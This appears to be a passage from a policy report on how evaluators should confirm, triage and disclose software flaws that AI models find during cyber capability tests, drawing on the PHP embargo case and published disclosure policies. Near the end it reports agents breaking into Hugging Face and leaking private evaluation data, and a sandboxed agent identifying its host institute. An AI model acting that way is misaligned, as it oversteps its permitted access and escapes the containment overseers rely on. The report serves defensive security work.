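At $150 an hour, the rate assumed in the plan for 200 tasks, the first method would cost about $570,000 and the second about $31,000. The researchers spent more than $40,000 on access to commercial models, which is more than the second method would have cost. These estimates cover only deciding which crashes are real flaws, not writing reports or answering maintainers' questions.

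The time needed depends heavily on how many crashes share a cause. If the 35 remaining crashes fell into 15 obvious groups, the engineer could examine one from each and finish in about 105 hours. If the crashes occurred only intermittently, each might take days.

### Confirming a flaw step by step

A crash or a captured flag is only a suspected hazard until someone confirms it. Wolf and colleagues describe the equivalent checks for a suspicious scan. The researcher makes sure that the scan belongs to the right person and that the machine was working properly, and repeats the test if possible. An expert then decides whether the scan shows something that probably matters, but does not have to reach a diagnosis.

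The engineer repeats the attack on a clean machine, using the exact version and settings from the original run. If it works only on the machine where the model ran, the model may have changed something there earlier. The engineer also checks that the fault is in the program and not in the test. Evaluators often write a small piece of code that feeds inputs directly into one part of a program, and this code can pass in data that the full program would reject. For a memory error, the engineer should try an ordinary build as well as one with sanitizers. The ordinary build may keep running normally, but the error could still be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to use corrupted memory without causing a crash.

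Programs usually leave a record of which functions were running when they crashed. To remove duplicates, engineers can start by grouping crashes with similar records. A person needs to check the groups, because one mistake can cause crashes in several places and two mistakes can cause a crash in the same place. The engineers also search the project's public bug reports in case somebody has already described the flaw.

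This step can also reveal incomplete repairs. *CyberGym* compared the models' crashes with the original ones and found 18 cases in which the maintainer had fixed only part of the problem, including one that affected the newest version. An evaluator who discarded every crash that resembled an old flaw would miss these cases, which deserve attention because the maintainer believes the problem is fixed.

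**Checking the current version.** A computer can rerun every input on the newest release, so it makes sense to do this before anyone spends time on duplicates. The engineer should repeat the check just before sending a report, since the maintainer may have fixed the flaw by then. Older releases that the maintainer still supports are also worth testing, because businesses may stay on them for years and they may still contain a flaw that a rewrite accidentally removed from the newest release. Finding the oldest affected version helps show how many people are exposed.

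Evaluators should judge the hazard's **severity** and **reach**. Severity depends on what an attacker could do and what access they would need first. A program that tries to read from an empty memory address will usually stop, which matters far more for a hospital server than for a photo viewer. A program that writes past the end of a block of memory is more worrying, because the flaw may let an attacker run their own code. Reach depends on how many people run the program, whether strangers can send it data over the internet, and which other products contain the same code.

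The engineer can usually estimate both without building a full exploit. For unfamiliar software, the evaluator may need an outside specialist, who should agree to secrecy before seeing the flaw. Wolf and colleagues want researchers to arrange and budget for this help before the first participant enrols. They say the head of the study, not the consultant, should make the final decision about disclosure. In the plan for 200 tasks, the security lead would make that decision.

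### Which findings are worth reporting

Medical bodies have mostly required a result to be valid, important and actionable before researchers return it to a participant. Wolf and colleagues report that a US advisory commission said in 1999 that the result should be scientifically confirmed and have significant implications for the person's health, and that there should be a treatment or some other way to respond. In 2004, a working group at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set a stricter test for genetic results, asking for at least a doubling of the risk of a serious disease and a proven treatment or means of prevention.

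Wolf and colleagues thought the last requirement too narrow for incidental findings, because people may want to know about a serious condition that nobody can treat. They grade findings by whether telling the participant is likely to do more good than harm. The last two columns of this table extend their grades to software.

| Grade and medical response | Medical example | Closest software finding | What the evaluator should do |
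|---|---|---|---|
| Strong net benefit: offer to disclose | A brain tumour | A flaw that lets a stranger take over a widely used server | Report it first |
| Possible net benefit: may disclose | A missing artery that could make a future stroke worse | A confirmed flaw that does limited damage or needs unusual access | Report it after the urgent ones |
| Unlikely net benefit: do not disclose | A lung nodule under 4 mm in a non-smoker | A crash that no attacker could cause or profit from | Treat it as an ordinary bug |

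Validity is the easiest of the three requirements to meet in software, because the evaluator can supply a proof of concept. Importance is harder to establish because, while a doctor considers what a finding means for one person, an evaluator has to multiply the damage by the number of people exposed, and often has only a rough idea of either. A moderate flaw in a library that thousands of products use may matter more than a critical flaw in a program with 50 users.

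"Actionable" should mean that somebody can do something about the hazard, whether or not a patch is possible. If the maintainer has abandoned a program, it may never get a patch, but its users could still switch off the dangerous feature or move to another program.

The medical rule fits the middle grade worst. In medicine, the same person may benefit from being told of a finding and be worried by it, so it is reasonable to leave doubtful cases to the researcher's discretion. A private report of a lesser flaw protects users without worrying them, so the evaluator should normally send one after confirming the flaw.

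Wolf and colleagues also put findings of unknown importance in the lowest grade, because they would worry participants without telling them anything useful. Software again needs a different rule. If an engineer can reliably make a program corrupt its own memory but can't tell whether an attacker could exploit the bug, the maintainer probably can, because they know the code. The evaluator should report the bug and say what remains unknown. This doesn't apply to a crash that nobody can repeat, because the maintainer would have nothing to work with.

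### When the burden is too great

Koplin and colleagues limit both the duty to search and the duty to rescue by what the effort would achieve and what the organisation can bear. In the *CyberGym* illustration, applying these limits leads to different conclusions about different parts of the search.

Rerunning stored inputs on the newest release takes little effort and eliminates most of the false leads. Any evaluator that has kept the inputs should do it, even a university group with a small budget. Examining the 35 remaining crashes takes one person about a month and has a good chance of finding serious flaws, so most evaluators should do that too. Nobody has a duty to investigate all 759 crashes by hand, which would take one engineer about two years and find the same nine flaws. Evaluators also don't have to run extra tests purely to look for flaws, just as Wolf and colleagues say that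 researchers need not take extra scans for a participant's benefit.

These answers will change as the work gets faster. If a model can reliably work out why a program crashed, examining 759 crashes could take days instead of years, and evaluators would have much less reason to leave them unexamined. Evaluators are likely to have this ability before most medical researchers do, because the tools they are testing could do the work.

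Evaluators also have more control over the burden than a hospital has over its patients' illnesses, because they decide how many programs to test and how many attempts to allow. A group that spends its whole budget running models should have run fewer tests, and can't fairly say afterwards that it couldn't afford to check the results. Even Miller and colleagues, who reject any duty to search, say researchers must spend whatever they need to handle the findings they do make.

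Sometimes the evaluators will still have more work than they can handle. Suppose three students expect five surviving crashes and get 200. They should start with the crashes that look most dangerous in the most widely used programs, and ask the model's developer or an experienced security team to help with the rest. Sending all 200 to the maintainers unchecked would shift the work to people who never agreed to the test.

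An evaluator should still read its logs before publishing them. A log may contain an input that breaks software people are using, and releasing it would put them in danger that the test created. An evaluator that lacks the resources to check its logs can keep them private, which takes almost no effort. The *CyberGym* researchers said they would withhold the inputs for the zero-days they found until a patch was available or 90 days had passed.

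## Reporting the hazard: to whom, when and in how much detail

An evaluator that has confirmed a flaw normally writes to the maintainer first. It then has to decide how long to keep quiet if no fix appears, who else to tell in the meantime, and how much detail to give each of them. Several organisations that find many flaws have published rules on this, and evaluators can borrow from them even though they weren't written for model tests.

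### Four disclosure policies

Anthropic currently gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for flaws rated critical or high and 45 days for the rest, and will publish sooner if a fix comes out sooner. A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw rated critical or high on 31 December 2026 will therefore have until 31 March 2027, while one who receives it a day later will have until 31 January.

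OpenAI doesn't commit to a timetable for disclosure. It usually waits for the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or is unlikely to act, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect people or the public interest. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI justifies this open-ended approach by saying that models will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to repair properly.

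Google's Project Zero made the 90-day deadline an informal standard and kept that deadline when it revised its policy in July 2025. If the maintainer fixes the flaw in time, the team holds back the technical details for another 30 days. The revision added a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero announces the affected product and the deadline but does not describe the flaw. CERT/CC, which handles reports from anyone, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists.

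| | Anthropic, from 2027 | OpenAI | Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45 | None | 90 days | 45 days |
| Extra time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Open-ended | 14 days if a fix is nearly ready | In exceptional cases |
| Attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, with up to 7 more | May publish at any time | 7 days, with up to 3 more | May publish early |
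| Maintainer doesn't answer | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days | May go to agencies or the public | Deadline keeps running | Deadline keeps running |
| Full details after a fix | About 30 days later | No fixed rule | 30 days later | No fixed rule |

OpenAI's approach suits a maintainer who is working hard on a difficult repair. But users can't tell when they will hear about a flaw, and OpenAI has to judge that a maintainer is failing before it can publish on that ground. A fixed deadline lets the finder publish without accusing the maintainer of failing. Anthropic's version leaves some room for argument, because the company generally accepts the maintainer's rating of a flaw's severity. A maintainer who downgrades a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days.

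None of the four policies has a clause about flaws found during a capability test. Anthropic's covers flaws that Anthropic discovers, which should include those its own staff find during a test. OpenAI's list of methods ends with "other methods as appropriate", which is broad enough to include a capability test. The "evaluations" on that list are reviews of outside software that OpenAI uses. Neither policy clearly covers a contractor such as Irregular, and Project Zero's deadlines are for its own team's discoveries. CERT/CC's policy applies to whatever people report to it, so it is the only one of the four that a small independent evaluator can use as it stands. Other outside evaluators need their own policy or a contract that specifies whose policy they will follow.

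### One flaw under two timetables

Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw in a file-sharing server that two volunteers maintain. The flaw lets a stranger read any file on the server, and everyone agrees that it is high severity. The evaluator reports it on Monday 1 February 2027. The volunteers might reply on 9 February, ask for more time and release a fix on 12 March, or they might never reply.

| Date | Anthropic's 2027 policy | Project Zero's 2025 policy |
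|---|---|---|
| By 8 February | Nothing public | Names the product and the deadline |
| 16 February | With no reply, a coordinator gets the report | No change |
| 3 March | Publishes if the volunteers are silent; otherwise extends to 17 March | No change |
| 12 March | Fix comes out and the flaw becomes public | Fix comes out, details stay private |
| 11 April | Full technical details, if there is a fix | Full technical details, if there is a fix |
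| 2 May | No change | Publishes if the volunteers are silent |

Full details come out on the same day under both policies if the volunteers fix the flaw, but Anthropic publishes 60 days earlier if they stay silent. Earlier publication helps users who can switch the server off or move to another program, but it exposes those who never see the announcement to attackers who do. Involving the coordinator from 16 February matters more than the exact deadline, because it gives someone with better contacts two weeks to find the volunteers.

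OpenAI's policy would add no dates to the table, because the company could publish at any point after deciding that further attempts to reach the volunteers were futile.

### What to put in the report

A maintainer needs enough detail to reproduce the flaw quickly. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) lists what the maintainers of the programming language PHP find most useful: the smallest script that triggers the problem, the exact version, the operating system and build settings, and any sanitizer output. Above all, they want to know which input an attacker controls, in what kind of application, and what the attacker gains. Reporters skimp on this more than on anything else, although it determines how severe the flaw is. The team also loses time on long, dramatic reports.

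Model-written reports tend to have these faults, so an engineer should cut them down before sending them. The evaluator should use the project's private reporting form. If the reply is slow, the evaluator should not open a public issue as a reminder, because that discloses the bug before a fix exists.

Evaluators can tell the maintainer how easily models find the flaw, which most people who report flaws can't. If three public models found it in 9 of 15 attempts, the maintainer should assume that attackers can find it too. If one unreleased model found it once in 50 attempts, the maintainer probably has more time to fix it. The report need not name the unreleased model.

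### How the PHP embargo broke

PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could, under the right conditions, let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. About a hundred companies were under the same embargo, which lasted most of the ten weeks between the first report and the fix.

In 2024, a PHP developer noticed signs of one of the flaws while repairing something that an outside audit had found, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The work repeatedly stalled because the team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, and because nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

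Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that Calif soon emailed Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, to ask for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit. Calif filed its report on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, as did the security company Wiz on 24 August.

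The demonstration made the repair the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, which the theoretical warning of 2024 had failed to do. This supports sending a proof of concept with a report. The repair was still slow. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that developers opened a proposed fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, after changing 390 files.

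PHP had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. Two days earlier, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News. The post came down, but screenshots spread. A picture of an attack tool and a short video of an attack also leaked. watchTowr, another security company, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and posted their catalogue numbers. PHP brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user said they had not known about any restrictions.

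The leaked material described the severity accurately but often got the remedy wrong. Daubois found that the most repeated advice, to switch off one setting, applied to only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's advisory listed first for the other flaw. If an embargo may break, the maintainer should have a short public notice ready that explains how users can protect themselves until the fix arrives.

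Even with official instructions, release day was chaotic. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had been installed.

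### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, which sells secure builds of open-source software, published repaired versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives both sides of the argument that followed. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that the bug was easy to find and exploit, that much about it was already public, and that other companies in the group had confirmed attacks. He said the rules allowed early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that nobody had confirmed a working attack, only that people were "probing, trying to exploit", and that Chainguard had acted without talking to the PHP team.

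Barnes sides with Adermann, mainly because someone is always probing, so an embargo that ended whenever someone probed would protect nobody. That seems right. Publishing a repaired version also lets attackers compare it with the old one and find the flaw, while everyone waiting for the official release remains exposed. Chainguard offered its builds to the public, not just to customers, but most servers don't run them.

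Some evidence supports Lorenc. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, and says mass activity began soon after the patches came out. The Foundation says its team had seen no working exploit by the time of release. Both accounts can be true, because the early attempts may have failed. They could have come from someone an insider had told, a defender testing its own systems, or an attacker who had found the flaw independently.

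All three policies that set deadlines treat active attacks as grounds for moving faster, and so does OpenAI's. An evaluator who adopts such a clause should define beforehand what counts as an active attack. A captured working exploit or a compromised server should count, but automated scans for PHP servers should not.

Anthropic's shorter deadline would have been hard to meet in this case. Counted from Calif's report of 11 August, the 30 days would have ended on 10 September and a 14-day extension on 24 September, the day before developers opened the proposed fix. A 90-day deadline would have run until 9 November. Anthropic reserves the right to allow more time for exceptionally complex repairs and would presumably have done so here. But flaws in widely used software often take the longest to repair, so an evaluator that uses a 30-day deadline should expect to make exceptions for some of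 its most important reports.

### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the company says it led the coalition that responded to the PHP flaws, while PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

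1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use strong models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws nearby.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor may need to adapt the fix to older versions, and a security company may write rules that block attacks before they reach a server.
3. Responders inform governments. For PHP these included the US cybersecurity agency CISA, two White House offices and partners abroad.
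4. Once the plans for the fix and its release have settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

How early an organisation is told about a flaw depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep the information confidential. Maintainers make the final decision. Each recipient gets only the detail its job requires, which might be a description of suspicious network traffic for one company and a working exploit for another. The group reconsiders the public disclosure date if attackers use the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public code change reveals it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

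For an evaluator, the most useful part is the rule that maintainers decide who else is told. If an evaluator finds a flaw in a library and warns a few large companies it works with, those companies could protect themselves, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the maintainer may not know that the embargo now includes them. The evaluator should suggest recipients and let the maintainer choose, unless the maintainer is silent or has refused to act.

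The process is weakest at the stages where it brings in more organisations. Lorenc says Chainguard learned from one of the original researchers that something was coming, four days before the group had confirmed any leak to the public. OpenAI acknowledges the problem. It has asked for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks and on how long embargoes should run, so it does not regard the plan as finished.

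Most flaws found in capability tests won't need the full five-stage process. A flaw in one phone app needs only a private report, a fix and an update. The full process makes sense for a flaw in something like PHP, where the maintainer's fix reaches most users only after other companies have packaged it.

### Whether secrecy still protects users

Some maintainers doubt that embargoes are worth this much trouble. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go, makes the case in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026). Maintainers used to treat security reports as a favour, because the reporter offered a rare insight and kept it secret while they wrote a fix. Valsorda argues that the insight is no longer rare and the secrecy protects much less, now that maintainers and attackers can run models nearly as good as any security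 researcher. The scarce resource is the time it takes to decide which of a model's findings are real.

Valsorda qualifies this in a footnote, noting that not everyone can run the strongest models yet and that openly available ones may take one to three months to catch up. But that is about as long as most embargoes last. The argument therefore supports an embargo for a flaw that only an unreleased model can find, provided the embargo ends before attackers get an equally good model. The developer that commissioned the test usually knows its planned release date and should share it with the evaluator, who can then ask the maintainer to aim for a fix before that date.

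The argument also depends on how often different people find the same flaw. Echo, a security company, compared what three models found and counted 121 separate issues. Only one issue appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in just one. Counting each model's discoveries separately gives 143, of which 43 (30%) matched a discovery by another model. On these figures, an attacker who used a different model in the same way would miss most of what the first model found.

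Other tests show more overlap. In *CyberGym*'s open-ended search, the stronger model also found more than half of the weaker one's zero-days. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Android apps, a few flaws accounted for almost half of the successful runs. Some flaws are easy to find and come up repeatedly, while many others appear only once. An attacker can also run a model many more times than a researcher comparing models is likely to.

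The PHP case is the best real example of rediscovery, and it supports Valsorda's view. Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could soon use, and Wiz found both flaws independently within two weeks of Calif's report. OpenAI reported on the same day as Calif, but this is weaker evidence because the two were working in the same programme. Chainguard found the flaw in one night with a simple prompt, but only after a researcher had mentioned that something was coming in PHP.

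Daubois traces the mechanism behind the flaw to PHP 5.3, released in 2009, though nobody has shown an attack on versions that old. A flaw can apparently go unreported for years, and then several finders can discover it within two weeks once models are good enough to spot it. Past rates of rediscovery are therefore a poor guide to how long an embargo will hold, particularly for well-known software that many people are searching with the same new models.

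Chainguard's experience casts doubt on Project Zero's early announcements. In 2025 it was reasonable to think that naming a product barely helped attackers. But if a hint that PHP had a serious flaw was enough for one company to find it overnight, naming a small program could be enough too. An evaluator can withhold the name and still prove later when it found the flaw. Anthropic (2026) publishes a hash of each finding on its public dashboard. A hash is a short code calculated from the full description, and the description can't be recovered from it. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

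The evidence favors shortening embargoes over abandoning them. Secrecy gave PHP's developers ten weeks to write a difficult fix, and the Foundation knew of no successful attack in that time. Valsorda suggests that attackers are as busy as maintainers sorting real findings from false ones, but an attacker needs only one good flaw, while a maintainer has to deal with all of them. Emily Fox of Red Hat also argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that AI's speed can't replace a human process based on trust. The PHP case suggests that trust is hard to maintain among a hundred companies, so it is better to keep the group small and the embargo short.

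### From a public fix to an exploit in five hours

Keeping a flaw secret is much less effective once the fix is visible. Open-source projects often add a fix to their public code before they release a new version, and someone who reads the change can work out what was wrong. This used to take skill and time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits, which makes embargoes less effective and faster releases more important.

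Irregular started one run 55 minutes after developers had merged a fix. GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly four hours to build an exploit that worked against unpatched software, and by then the fix had been public for about five hours.

At that speed, an attacker could have built an exploit in the six hours between Chainguard's early release and the official one. The PHP fix might have taken longer to decipher because it was spread over 390 files. But there was still a real risk during those hours, when Chainguard was the only supplier that had protected its users.

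Anthropic and Project Zero both wait about 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. The delay still hinders attackers who lack a strong model or don't want to pay for one, but it does little against anyone who can give the fix to a model such as Sol. So users should install fixes for serious flaws within hours where they can.

An evaluator can help by asking how the maintainer plans to publish the fix. If the project can prepare it privately and release the code and the new version at the same time, attackers get no head start. If it can't, the evaluator should treat the merge as the end of the embargo and have advice to users ready by then.

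### The load on maintainers

Shorter embargoes only work if maintainers can keep up, and many can't. By 2 November 2026, according to its dashboard, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports. The final share patched will be higher, because many reports were recent and some projects may have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing. Even so, thousands of the flaws Anthropic's models had found were still unpatched.

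Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of those to be real, though this includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

PHP's security team is better organised than most projects' teams, but it also has a backlog. Between 1 July and mid-October it published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports, about seven for every flaw published, because they were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a security flaw. Daubois says that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. Other maintainers have stopped taking reports for a while. Valsorda mentions that curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge range of products, closed its reporting channels for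 a month in the summer.

The people who install fixes are also overloaded. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that flaw disclosures in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. In the following days, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggested that rushed patches were breaking things. A tight deadline can therefore harm users even when the maintainer meets it.

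Anthropic says it won't send many findings to one project without first trying to agree on a pace that the maintainers can sustain, except when attackers are already using a flaw. An evaluator should do the same. It should tell the maintainers how many reports are waiting and how serious the worst are, then send the most serious ones first. If it sends 20 reports on one day, 20 deadlines expire together, and a small team will miss most of them. But waiting leaves users exposed to flaws that the maintainers haven't heard about. If the queue would take longer than a few months to clear, the evaluator should look for people who can help write the fixes instead of stretching the schedule further.

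**Human review.** Every report should come from an engineer who has reproduced the flaw. PHP's team asks for this explicitly, and OpenAI's policy requires a security engineer to review whatever an automated system finds. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the programme in June, says its engineers review findings so that the programme reduces the maintainers' burden.

Anthropic's practice is harder to assess. Its policy says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each report. Yet 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed flaws (63%) went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and the dashboard says these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed others, so the figures don't prove that the company broke its rule. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says some totals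 fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate other Anthropic findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time discovering these duplicates themselves.

An evaluator reporting 40 flaws has much less excuse for sending duplicates than a company reporting 5,000. If a maintainer asks for raw findings, perhaps because it has its own model to sort them, the evaluator can send them clearly labelled as unchecked.

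**Offering fixes.** Anthropic includes a suggested patch when it has the source code and its tools have produced one, and says whether a model wrote it. If the flaw is a missing check in a single function, this may save the maintainer hours. For the PHP flaw, choosing a fix was harder than writing one. The team had several possible fixes in 2024 and couldn't decide which side effects to accept, so an outsider's patch would have added another option to debate.

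An evaluator may help more by testing the maintainer's fix than by writing one. It already has a model that can break the program, so it can run that model on the repaired version before release to check for other ways to break it. Such testing is part of the first stage of OpenAI's plan and could catch incomplete repairs like those in *CyberGym*.

### Legal duties to report

The European Union and China both have laws about reporting flaws, but these place most of the duties on the companies that make the software.

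Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours after learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

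An evaluator who doesn't make the software has no such duty. A successful attack in a test doesn't create one for the manufacturer either, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw on someone's system without permission. But the Act lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily to a national response team or to ENISA, so evaluators can report it there when a European maintainer doesn't answer.

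Some AI developers will have a stronger duty from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its own product, including an open-source component, will have to report it to whoever maintains that component. Many AI developers sell desktop applications and coding tools that contain open-source libraries. If a developer's capability test reveals a flaw in a library that its own product uses, the Act will arguably require a report, even though the test was meant to measure a model. The duty would not cover flaws in software that the developer used only as a target.

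China's rules on flaws in network products, in force since September 2021, apply to people in China who look for flaws as well as to companies that make software. A maker must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules encourage finders to tell the maker but don't require it. They generally forbid finders from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, releasing tools for exploiting it, or giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the maker.

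An evaluator in China that tests a model for a foreign developer could break the last rule by handing over the full results, and could not send an unpublished flaw to CERT/CC. Its contract should therefore let it remove details of unpublished flaws before it delivers the scores. When an evaluator elsewhere reports a flaw to a Chinese maker, the report starts the two-day clock, and the Chinese government may then know about the flaw well before a fix exists. The evaluator should normally still send the report, because withholding it would leave the maker's customers exposed. If the same flaw affects products from other countries, the evaluator should tell their makers on the same day.

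## Keeping an unpatched flaw for further testing

An evaluator that reports a flaw may lose a good test question, because models can remember or look up the answer once it is published. When Irregular introduced FrontierCyber, its suite of tasks on current software, it noted that a disclosed finding "cannot be reused as an uncontaminated evaluation". Evaluators therefore have a reason to delay reporting a flaw, even though the people exposed to it need a fix as soon as possible.

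Further testing is a weaker reason to delay a private report than it seems, because models can't learn from a confidential message to a maintainer. The flaw loses its value as a test question only when a fix or an advisory becomes public, and even then only for models that can search the internet or that developers trained on later data. An evaluator that wants to compare today's models can report the flaw at once, keep a copy of the vulnerable software and finish the comparison offline. Waiting mainly helps with testing models that nobody has trained yet, which may be months away. A delay of a few days would therefore gain the evaluator very little, and waiting for those models could leave users exposed for months.

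A flaw that a model has found is also a biased test question. Suppose two models each find half the flaws in a program, but mostly different ones. If the evaluator builds its next test from the first model's discoveries, the first model will look much stronger than the second, even though both found the same number of flaws. In Echo's comparison of three models, most issues turned up in only one model's results, which suggests that the bias could be large.

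Some maintainers also develop models. Google maintains the V8 engine, for example, so an evaluator that reports a V8 flaw is telling a company whose next model it may want to test on that flaw. The evaluator can still report the flaw without delay and either ask Google's security staff to keep the report from the people who train models or leave that flaw out when it tests Google's models.

### Testing models during the embargo

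Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models on unpatched flaws they had reported privately. They wanted to know whether models are better at attacking software or repairing it, without published answers affecting the result. They built five test environments, each with a target program and its own grading tests. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth used a protocol variant they built themselves.

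Seven combinations of model and software agent attempted the tasks, with up to three hours for each. Attackers had to submit a working exploit, and defenders a repair that stopped attacks without breaking the program. Both received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit.

Repairs scored higher on average in two environments, by 0.17 and 0.06. Attacks scored higher in the other three, by 0.19 to 0.52, and in two of those, no repair in the comparison earned any credit. The scores don't show that attacking is easier in general, because the two tasks have different standards of success and the researchers chose software they knew well.

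The researchers examined 524 intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working, some of them in the middle of a repair. In 92 of these, another exploit still succeeded. This is the best argument for testing a reported flaw further. A maintainer about to release a fix would want to know about a second exploit, and the evaluator may be the only one who has it. An evaluator that continues testing during an embargo should therefore send the maintainer any new exploits as well as record the scores.

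The experiment provides less evidence about how much secrecy improves a test. The researchers also used 209 publicly disclosed flaws, and GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them. On the unpublished tasks, the highest average attack score for any system was 0.60. Models may have done better on the public flaws because they had seen the answers, but those tasks were of a different kind and came with details of the crash. Heldt and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of disclosure from task difficulty. An evaluator who wants to delay a report to get a cleaner measurement therefore can't use this study to estimate how much cleaner it would be.

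The researchers withheld the names of the target programs, the types of weakness, the code, the instructions to the models, the patches and the logs. Readers can recalculate the results from anonymised scores but can't repeat the tests unless the researchers grant them access. Withholding these details was right while the flaws were unpatched. But like Irregular, the researchers don't say when they reported the flaws, so outsiders can't tell how long the maintainers had known about each one when testing began.

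Reporting the flaw to its maintainer before testing further removes most of the conflict of interest. But an evaluator that is still using the flaw has less reason to press a slow maintainer for a fix and more reason to grant an extension. It should set the disclosure deadline in its first report, and someone who has no use for the test should decide on any extension. The evaluator should also tell the maintainer that testing is continuing, because further tests create more exploits that could leak.

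### Where the copies go

Keeping a flaw for testing means making many copies of it. The vulnerable program goes into every run, and successful runs leave exploits in transcripts, backups and graders' files. Heldt and colleagues used hosted services to reach models from six developers in the United States and China, so the material also passed through computers they didn't control.

Before sending an unpatched flaw to such a service, an evaluator should find out how long the service keeps requests, who can read them and whether anyone may train models on them. The safest arrangement is zero retention, where the service deletes each request after answering it. This may be hard to get for a hacking test, because providers often keep suspicious traffic to look for abuse. If the model being tested is openly available, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines.

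If a provider does train on the logs, a later model may learn the exploit and help strangers use it on machines that still lack the fix. Training on the logs would also spoil the evaluator's test question, possibly without the evaluator knowing. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw can be missing from public sources and still be in a model's training data.

Models can also leak the material themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, once placed an agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can do that might also find an exploit left over from an earlier run. The danger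 is greater if the agent can send data out, and CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that internet access was standard in its hacking tests.

Evaluators should store exploits encrypted on a system that no tested model can reach, and keep a record of every copy. If a task needs an exploit, they should supply it for that run only. Tests of discovery don't need the exploit, because the model has to find the flaw itself.

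Even a government with large security agencies can lose control of such tools. When the White House published its rules on keeping flaws, The Washington Times (2017) noted that the US had recently lost classified hacking tools that were then used in large attacks. One of these, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many machines didn't have it. So even after a patch comes out, an evaluator should keep guarding the exploit or delete it.

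### Governments that may want to keep the flaw

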